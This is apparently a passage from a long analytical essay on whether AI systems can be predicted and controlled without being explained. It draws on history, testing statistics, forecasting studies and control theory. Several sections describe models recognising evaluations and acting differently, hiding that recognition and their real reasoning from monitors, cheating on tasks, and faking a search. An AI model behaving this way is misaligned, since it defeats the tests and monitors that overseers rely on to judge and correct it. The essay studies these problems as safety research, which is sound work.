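The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. Neurons also release chemicals that affect neurons they are not wired to. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Researchers have still explained parts of the worm's behaviour, such as the circuit that makes it back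 away from a touch on the head.

The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, far fewer than a language model, which could be a reason to think that AI systems will always be opaque. But much of the difficulty in understanding the worm came from missing measurements, and researchers can record every weight and activation in an artificial network.

| Case | In use from | Main explanations | Lag | How people kept it safe meanwhile | What ignorance cost |
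|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine (heat into work) | 1712 | 1824, 1850 | 112–138 years | Not the main danger | Wasted coal |
| Steam boiler (why metal breaks) | 1712 | 1921, 1950s | 209 years or more | Low pressure at first; later pressure tests, inspection and codes | A share of thousands of deaths |
| Smallpox vaccination | 1796 | 1890, 1957 | 94–161 years | Watching who fell ill; revaccination | Infections such as syphilis; fading protection |
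| General anaesthesia | 1846 | Incomplete | 180 years so far | Careful dosing, monitoring, training | Deaths under chloroform |
| Aspirin | 1899 | 1971 | 72 years | Doses set by experience | Delay in preventing heart attacks |
| Worm's nervous system | Wiring published in 1986 | Incomplete | 40 years so far | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### Counting the unsolved cases

People who cite steam engines and aspirin as reassurance about AI are choosing technologies that were eventually explained. These examples cannot show how often people find such explanations, and they make the wait for an explanation look shorter than it is.

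To see how much difference this makes, take the four explained technologies in the table and use the lags of 138, 209, 94 and 72 years. They average 128 years. Then add four medical treatments that still lack a full explanation: general anaesthesia (180 years so far), paracetamol (133 years since doctors first tried it), electroconvulsive therapy for depression (88) and lithium for mood disorders (77). Leaving these out would ignore 478 years of waiting. If every year brings the same small chance of an explanation, the best estimate of the average wait is

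total years waited / number of explanations = (513 + 478) / 4 ≈ 248 years

Counting the unsolved cases therefore nearly doubles the estimate. The number means little, because these eight cases are not a random sample and science moves faster than it did in 1712. Cases that were explained quickly are also easy to forget. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and by 1912 Max von Laue had shown that they behave as waves, like light. Adding this case, with its lag of 17 years, lowers the estimate to about 202 years.

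Lists of famous technologies also omit those that people gave up. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. Researchers did not identify a protein through which it causes these defects until 2010. Doctors did not need to explain the harm to stop it, but they had to notice the pattern, and they did so only after those children had been harmed.

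Selection bias weakens the reassuring story without rescuing the permanence premise. Deep neural networks have been in wide use since about 2012, or fourteen years. If the average wait for an explanation were 128 years, with the same chance every year, the probability of still waiting after fourteen would be

e^(−14/128) ≈ 0.90

If the opacity were permanent, the probability would be 1. The two probabilities are so close that fourteen years without a full explanation is hardly any evidence that the opacity is permanent. If the average wait were longer, the evidence would be even weaker.

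### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London draws a different lesson from aspirin and lithium. In 2019 he argued that doctors often have good evidence that a treatment works without knowing why, so they should not reject an accurate AI system just because nobody can explain it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid straightforward uses of such systems, but calls London's argument the best objection to its view.

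London thinks that rigorous testing can be better grounds for action than a theory, especially in a field where many theories turn out to be false. He does not claim that an explanation will eventually come. The history of surgery supports his case for testing. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast along with the chest muscles, because they thought that taking more tissue would stop the cancer coming back. Trials that began in the 1970s showed that patients lived just as long after smaller operations, so the surgeons' explanation had led them to harm their patients.

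One reply is that test results for AI systems do not carry over to new settings as well as drug trial results do. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* argues against London that a model's performance can drop severely even at another hospital in the same city. Two hospitals may use different scanners or treat different kinds of patients, while a drug acts on much the same human biology in both. This is a good reason to test a model again wherever people use it, though drug trials can also mislead when the patients in the clinic are older or sicker than those in the trial.

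Accuracy can mislead in another way. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate overall, and had probably learned the same pattern where nobody could see it. London's standard still works if the test measures what happens to patients when doctors follow the system's advice, not just how well the system predicts old records. But a trial would have had to harm patients to reveal a problem that researchers found by reading the rule.

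*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* compares AI to paracetamol and MRI scanners, which many clinicians use without fully understanding them. Paracetamol is the better comparison, because physicists understand MRI scanners very well even if clinicians don't. Explanations also have risks. According to the same paper, clinicians seem to become worse at spotting a model's major errors when the model emphasises explainability.

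### How far an AI system is like a boiler

Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, calls our lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". But Dean Ball, writing about Cammarata's essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in October 2026, said that steam engines are a precedent. For a long time, he wrote, people knew only that the engines worked, and scientific inquiry eventually produced thermodynamics.

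Ball is right that people have often used what they could not explain, but the steam engine is not a close match. Newcomen understood each part of his engine but lacked the general theory, whereas AI developers know the mathematics of training but not what most of the resulting parts do. Amodei says that AI systems are grown more than they are built, like a plant, which suggests selective breeding as a better precedent. Farmers bred wheat and cattle for thousands of years, selecting for results, without knowing what they were changing inside the organism. Amodei's claim that the opacity of AI is unprecedented is therefore too strong if it covers everything people have ever made, but more plausible if it covers only things of comparable power and generality.

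The comparison with steam is older than chatbots. Memex's *Steam coming out of your subroutines?* discusses a paper in which the engineer Nancy Leveson drew lessons for ordinary software from high-pressure engines. But AI systems differ from boilers in ways that make slow, empirical learning harder. Langlois and colleagues think steamboats became safer partly because their basic design settled early, so each small improvement could build on the last. AI companies release new models every few months, and the results of testing one model may not hold for the next. Nearly all of today's language models share a basic design, the transformer, so the difference is smaller than it sounds, but changes in size and training can still alter a model's behaviour.

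A boiler also has no goals and cannot act differently because it is being inspected, so a water-pressure test does not have to account for deception. A language model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result. Amodei compares questioning a model to detect deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which can be informative but is obviously unreliable.

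Boiler engineers could also learn from disasters because, as ASME observes, the consequences of boiler explosions were mostly local. Even after the Sultana explosion, people could change the rules and carry on. This way of learning would be unacceptable for an AI failure that people could not recover from, but it is still available for most AI failures, such as a bad loan decision or a faulty program.

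Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argues that AI, unlike earlier technologies, does not behave in understandable ways. Its main example is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which for about a day in May 2025 answered unrelated questions with false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. This example supports the argument less than it seems to, because the article itself suggests that someone probably gave the chatbot a badly written instruction, which would be an ordinary human error with a findable cause.

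Other differences make AI systems easier to study than boilers were. Ball points out that researchers have "perfect information" about what happens inside a neural network, while in most natural sciences getting the data is a major obstacle. Once the Franklin Institute had blown up a boiler, it could not test that boiler again, but AI researchers can run the same model on the same input as often as they like, and change one number at a time. They can also plant faults. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools.

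AI systems can also do some of the work. Ball thinks AI agents could do much of the analysis of neurons on a massive scale. Welding is a loose precedent, since it made boilers safer but needed electricity from steam engines, which had boilers of their own. However, a weld can be strong even if the boiler that powered it was in poor condition, whereas a fault in one AI system could make its account of another wrong. People would therefore have to check its findings by experiment.

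Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that some AI companies argue people do not need to fully understand a technology to tame or trust it. For boilers and anaesthetics this turned out to be largely true, but only after many deaths, and the companies cannot assume that learning will do less harm this time. The historical cases count against treating present opacity as permanent, but they give no basis for forecasting when it will end. Amodei said in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years. No explanation in the table came that quickly, although none of those researchers had his advantages. He also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so even if he is right about interpretability, the explanation may come years after the systems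 that most need it.

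## Predicting a system without explaining it

If advanced AI systems arrive before anyone can explain them, people will have to judge them by their behaviour. According to Premise 3, this cannot work, because nobody can predict a system that nobody can explain. Many people find this obvious. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, for example, goes from "impenetrable" inner workings to "fundamentally unexplainable and unpredictable" in a single sentence.

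Physicists faced the same problem earlier. According to Crooked Timber, they used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from a huge number of random trials, even though nobody could in practice follow the steps. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this with a view they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a researcher has good reason to believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the pump works.

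It is hard to tell whether a process is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four kinds of evidence. Researchers can check the program against its equations and its results against measurements. They can see whether differently built models agree, and look at how similar methods have done before. They can also ask experts, though Durán and Formanek think this is weak evidence on its own. One of their examples compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole populations. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population simulation put the share of people affected 5–10% higher, so the forecast of the timing deserves more trust than the forecast of the size.

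Language models lack some of this support because no equation specifies what a chatbot should answer, so we have to rely more on its track record. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning but warns that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored about 95% on some 1,850 ID photos. Durán argues that facial traits alone are not a good reason to believe that someone is a criminal, however well the network sorts the photos.

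He also doubts that the score would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photos. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), reliability in use often falls below accuracy on curated test data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that comparing a doctor with an AI system at different levels of description can also give different verdicts. The system might be better across all patients, for instance, but worse for those over eighty.

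A track record supports predictions only about conditions like those that produced it. Within those conditions, one can calculate how much support it provides.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a system has passed n independent tests without a single failure. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

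(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%, because at any higher rate fewer than one such series in twenty would have no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Mechanical and electrical engineers use similar tests, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains. The calculation does not depend on how the system works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a pump. Undecidability is not an obstacle either, because the tester wants a failure rate, not a guarantee about every input.

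If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests don't show that, and it would take about three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one model produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. Counting gibberish as a failure would raise the first model's failure rate but hardly change the second's.

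A clean record is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a run of harmless answers should shift the odds between two possible rates of harmful answers, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 harmless answers in a row shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 harmless answers shift the odds by a factor of only 1.3. If they are one in a million and half that, a tenfold shift would take about 4.6 million harmless answers.

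Better tests need fewer repetitions. Kaur imagines a procedure that gets harmful output from an unsafe model nine times in ten and from a safe model one time in ten. If it fails to get harmful output once, that is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. Kaur invented these success rates, though, and nobody knows the real ones for a new model.

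The tests also need to be independent, which 3,000 rewordings of one question are not. A developer who keeps adjusting a system until it passes a fixed set of tests learns little about how it will do on other tests.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

A model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and comply once, so a tester who asks only once will probably see a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability that each request would produce the harmful behaviour, and looked at the ten highest probabilities. On a suitable mathematical scale, the highest probabilities rise in roughly a straight line as the number of requests is multiplied, so they could extend the line to forecast the risk among many more requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their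 misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are rough, but they can alert a developer to a risk even when every answer in the test was harmless. The method assumes that the later requests are of the same kind as the ones tested.

Testers also have to worry about kinds of failure that they have never seen. Yampolskiy warns that even a worst-case analysis may leave out such "unknown unknowns". It is possible to estimate how likely they are, however. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species:

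chance of something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total observations

Suppose 2,000 test sessions produce a dozen kinds of failure, four of which occur only once. The chance that the next session will produce a new kind is then about 4/2,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a related method that puts an upper limit on this chance. The limit stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. But the sessions have to resemble future use, or the developer has to know how they differ. The limit also doesn't measure how severe a new kind of failure would be.

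The most realistic evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that compared forecasts with what models did after release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next answer, and counted how often it misbehaved. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases. When the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. An older method, which used prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

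Williams and colleagues badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 times in 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2. Overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. That is disappointing for the method, but it doesn't help premise 3, because this assumption is also a prediction, and it requires even less understanding of the model.

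These results cover fairly common failures in ordinary conversations. As Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Premise 3 is therefore false for many of the failure rates developers care about, but nobody has refuted it for the rarest and worst failures.

### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

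Yampolskiy separately argues that people cannot always predict what a superintelligence would decide. Anyone who could would be able to make all the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter than people. The argument is fairly convincing if it means that nobody can work out every decision in advance by thinking. However, people could still predict some of the decisions, and the argument does not cover outcomes.

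Chess shows the difference. The usual rating system predicts a player's average score per game from d, the number of points by which the player's rating exceeds the opponent's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess engine rated 800 points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The ratings come entirely from past results, so someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could make this prediction. A stronger engine's victory is easier to predict, even though it makes more moves that its opponent does not foresee.

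Predicting an outcome is enough if the prediction covers everything one cares about. The prediction that a chess engine will win nearly does, because the rules limit how it can win. But a shopkeeper who tells an AI agent to increase profits might correctly predict that profits will rise without foreseeing that the agent will lie to customers. Such predictions also require knowing the system's goal, which is easy with a chess engine but is often part of what people want to find out about a language model. And predicting that the engine will win does little to help its opponent avoid losing.

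A record of victories can also mislead. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, then learned that program's strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without help from a computer. KataGo's earlier opponents had mostly been trying to play good Go, so its record did not show how it would perform against this strategy.

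### Sudden jumps

Predicting the next generation of models is harder, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Some regularities help. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as the model grows. With enough data and training, the loss was roughly proportional to

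N^(−0.076)

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84, a reduction of about 16%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Researchers had only partial theories of why such laws hold, and the forecast did not depend on any of them.

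But users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Versions of GPT-3, for example, did little arithmetic correctly until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. This suggested that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

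Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that harsh ways of scoring create many of these jumps. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets no credit unless every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability a, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is a²⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a fully correct 20-token answer |
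|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A small rise in per-token accuracy, from 90% to 99%, lifts the score from 12% to 82%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also created apparent jumps in image networks by scoring them strictly.

The jump may still matter to users, because a bank account number with one wrong digit is useless. But the reply shows that someone who had tracked the accuracy per token could have seen the jump coming. It is easier to pick the right measure after the jump has happened. The addition network's late jump had also been building gradually, but Nanda and colleagues needed an explanation of the network to know what to measure. Explanation can therefore help prediction, even though prediction is possible without it.

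Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases it examined. Forecasts are better once a model exists. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a few known benchmark scores for each new model to predict the rest. For GPT-4.1, the median error was 7.3 points with one known score and 2.4 points with ten. This method reduces the testing needed, but developers can't use it to anticipate a model's abilities before training.

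Progress also looks steadier when many abilities are averaged together. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167. But Epoch found that progress had become about 90% faster after April 2024, so a forecast based on the older trend would have been too low. A steady average can also hide jumps in single abilities, including dangerous ones.

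AI performance on long tasks is now difficult even to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had already reached at least that level. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on whether the trend in task length is continuing or speeding up, which will be hard to tell until there are good measurements of longer tasks.

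### When a model recognises the test

All these methods of forecasting failures assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, threatens that assumption. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour in conventional tests, it classified 98.9–100% of them as tests, compared with only about 5% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. It classified the simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

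A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether recognition affects behaviour. Some studies find little effect, while others find that models behave more safely when they recognise a test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that found an effect in the opposite direction. The study compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether they detected the test. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.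 The test only approximately matched the real situations, but the result suggests that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Even successive versions of a model can react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took only a couple of days, and the author calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a correction that works for one version may be wrong for the next.

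Companies do not always report the information needed for such a correction. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had shaped one of the model's choices. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in another case an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

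If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean tests applies only to its behaviour in tests, and running more of the same tests won't show how it behaves elsewhere. The tests may not be independent either. Kaur notes that a model might adopt a single strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, in which case the 3,000 results would mostly repeat the same information.

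### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for warning signs. To test whether the reasoning reflects the real cause of an answer, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably the cause, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that models often mentioned using the hint less than a fifth of the time. But models vary a lot. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of twelve open-weight models in which the share of faithful reasoning ranged from about 40% to 90%.

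Written reasoning can also fail to reveal that a model has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked the models afterwards, the newer one identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for the older one. Yet it mentioned the test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11%. Someone who relied only on unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

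A plan to deceive a user in a model's written reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence of safety. Access to the reasoning may not improve forecasts of failure rates much. When Williams and colleagues used public conversations to forecast misaligned behaviour, their average error was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

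When a model can recognise tests, examining its internals may be more useful than reading its output. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This required access to the model's internals but not a full explanation of the model.

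## Controlling a system without explaining it

Engineers have long controlled systems without a full account of how they work, and heating a room is a simple example.

Suppose a room should be at 20 °C, it is 0 °C outside, and nobody has measured how fast heat leaks through the walls. A simple controller supplies one kilowatt of heat for each degree of error, which is the target temperature minus the measured one. If each kilowatt keeps the room another 5 degrees warmer than outdoors, the room settles at about 16.7 °C, where the error is 3.3 degrees and the heater's 3.3 kilowatts are enough to hold it there. It can't settle at 20 °C, because the error would be zero and the heater would switch off.

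Engineers fix this by adding a running total of past errors, called the integral:

u(t) = K · ( e(t) + (1/Tᵢ) ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ )

Here u is the heater's power, K sets how strongly the controller reacts, and Tᵢ sets how slowly the running total takes effect. The textbook chapter *PID Control* argues that the steady error must now be zero. If the room settled at any other error, the running total would keep changing, and so would the heater's power, so the room would not have settled. In the example, the power rises to 4 kilowatts and the room reaches 20 °C. If the walls leaked twice as much heat, the power would rise to 8 kilowatts, even though the formula contains no figure for the heat loss.

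Boyd's lecture notes *Integral action* show that this result holds even if the heater's long-run effect on the room changes a lot, as long as the system remains stable. If the controller reacts too strongly, the temperature swings up and down instead of settling. The heater must also be powerful enough, and it must warm the room rather than cool it. Someone therefore needs to know which way the room's temperature responds and roughly how fast, but they can learn both by trying the heater.

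This controller makes no forecast. A common extension adds a third term based on how fast the error is changing, which in effect predicts that the error will keep changing at the same rate for a short while. This prediction requires no knowledge of the walls. The thermostat is therefore a counterexample to premise 4 if "predict" means foreseeing the exact output. It also shows that "nobody can control it" does not follow directly from "nobody can explain it".

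Feedback lets a controller measure the quantity it controls instead of predicting it from knowledge of the system. In the online discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one reader asked whether a controller could regulate a room's temperature with only an outdoor thermometer. Another replied that it would need information about how well the walls conduct heat, how powerful the heater is, how many people and pets are in the room, and how warm the adjoining rooms are. A controller with an indoor thermometer needs none of this information.

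### The theorem that every good regulator is a model

The best-known theoretical argument on the other side comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that making a model is a necessary part of control. In their setup, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. They measure success by how little the outcome varies, using its entropy:

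H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more spread out.

Suppose nights are mild, cool or cold, equally often, and a room is comfortable if its heater runs on low on mild nights, medium on cool nights and high on cold nights. If the regulator always chooses the matching setting, the outcome has zero entropy. If it instead tosses a coin between medium and high on cold nights, the room is chilly one night in six, and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits. Conant and Ashby show that this kind of randomness never helps. If the regulator's actions in the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, it can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common overall. If two actions in that state lead to the same outcome, it can always choose the same one without changing the entropy.

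The simplest optimal regulator therefore always does the same thing in the same state. In the example, it follows a list that gives low for mild nights, medium for cool ones and high for cold ones. Conant and Ashby call such a list a model of the system, but it only matches inputs to outputs and contains nothing about walls or heat. They compare it to the "Black Box" case, which ignores a system's internal states. They also say that the model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", so no person has to understand it. Even if the theorem is accepted in full, it doesn't show that people must understand a system's inner workings to control it.

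Critics think it shows even less. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complex, as Conant and Ashby admit in their paper, although their title claims it covers every good regulator. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a regulator that does the same thing in every state can also count as a model. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 °F (177 °C) would meet the low-entropy standard. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this definition of a model is so permissive that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models.

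Virgo and colleagues use a different definition of a model to prove a more general theorem than Conant and Ashby's. An observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer can interpret a doorstop holding a door open as having the unchanging belief that the door is in a position where it will stay open. The interpretation is informative for a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers should always start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not think this follows from their own theorem.

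The thermostat has a model in a similarly weak sense. Once the room's temperature is steady, the heater's power equals the heat loss, so an observer could work out the heat loss from the heater's power. The thermostat works without anyone having to enter or read that figure.

Conant and Ashby make a better point elsewhere in the paper when they call control that responds to errors "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method", because an error has to happen before the controller can correct it. A cow's nervous system, by contrast, can sense cold air at the skin and react before the blood cools. Correcting errors afterwards is good enough when they do no harm, as with an hour in a chilly room, but some AI failures might be impossible to recover from. Preventing those requires people to foresee the danger or limit what the system can do. This supports a narrower version of premise 4, in which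 "predict" means knowing the range of a system's behaviour.

### Ashby's law and the off switch

Ashby is also known for the law of requisite variety, which the Cybernetics Society quotes in his own words: "only variety can destroy variety". Variety here means the number of different states or actions available. Suppose a system can face twelve kinds of disturbance, and a regulator has three responses. If a given response always turns different disturbances into different outcomes, then

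number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

so there will be at least four different outcomes, however cleverly the regulator chooses. To hold the outcome constant, it would need twelve responses.

The law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator has and, in some versions, how much information it has for choosing between them. Principia Cybernetica's *Law of Requisite Variety* includes both. Neither requires an explanation of how the system works. The version that counts responses also assumes that a single response cannot deal with several disturbances. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the counterexample of a bacterium, which has only two actions, moving randomly more or less often, but copes with a complex environment.

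An off switch is another counterexample, because it stops a program whatever the program was doing. An overseer who can only let a system continue or stop it can therefore prevent many kinds of harm, if the switch works and they use it in time. But they can't get much useful work out of the system that way. Someone who wants an AI agent to write code, send emails and spend money has to distinguish a very large number of acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

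So the law gives some support to the claim that systems more capable than their overseers are hard to control. A fast agent can do more different things than a person can check. Developers can increase the overseers' variety by using other AI systems as monitors, but they then have to know how reliable those monitors are. None of this proves Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

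### A room does not anticipate its thermostat

Suppose the thermometer reads two degrees too high. The controller will still bring the reading to 20 °C, but the room will be at 18 °C. Feedback controls what people measure, which may not be what they care about. A participant in the discussion of the good regulator theorem makes the same point about a robot that estimates its position from how far its wheels have turned. The robot controls that estimate, and its real position can drift away from it.

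AI developers face a harder version of this problem. They measure a model's behaviour in tests and train it until the measurements improve, but because of evaluation awareness, the error depends on whether the model recognises the test instead of staying at a fixed two degrees. More training on the same tests could widen the gap between measured and actual behaviour by rewarding the model for recognising tests rather than for behaving well. A room loses the same amount of heat whether or not anyone is checking the thermometer, but an AI agent may act on what it expects its overseers to do.

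This is the main reason not to assume that feedback will work as well for advanced AI as it does for a thermostat. It makes feedback less reliable but not useless. Someone who doubts an agent's report of its purchases can check the bank's records, just as they could check a thermometer against a second one. This works best if the agent cannot alter the records. Fooling several independent checks may be much harder than fooling one, although a sufficiently capable agent might still do it.

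### Kroll's case against inscrutability

Kroll calls the idea of a purely opaque computer system a category error, because it treats the mechanics of a tool as the thing that needs explaining. He thinks people should instead ask what the tool is for, why its designers built it that way, and what evidence there is that it does its job.

He distinguishes two ways to understand a system without tracing its mechanism. The first is through its design. Aircraft engineers, for example, start from properties that must always hold, which gives reviewers something definite to check. One such property is that moving a cockpit control moves the right part of the wing or tail. To ensure this, engineers may fit several motors to move that part, in case one fails.

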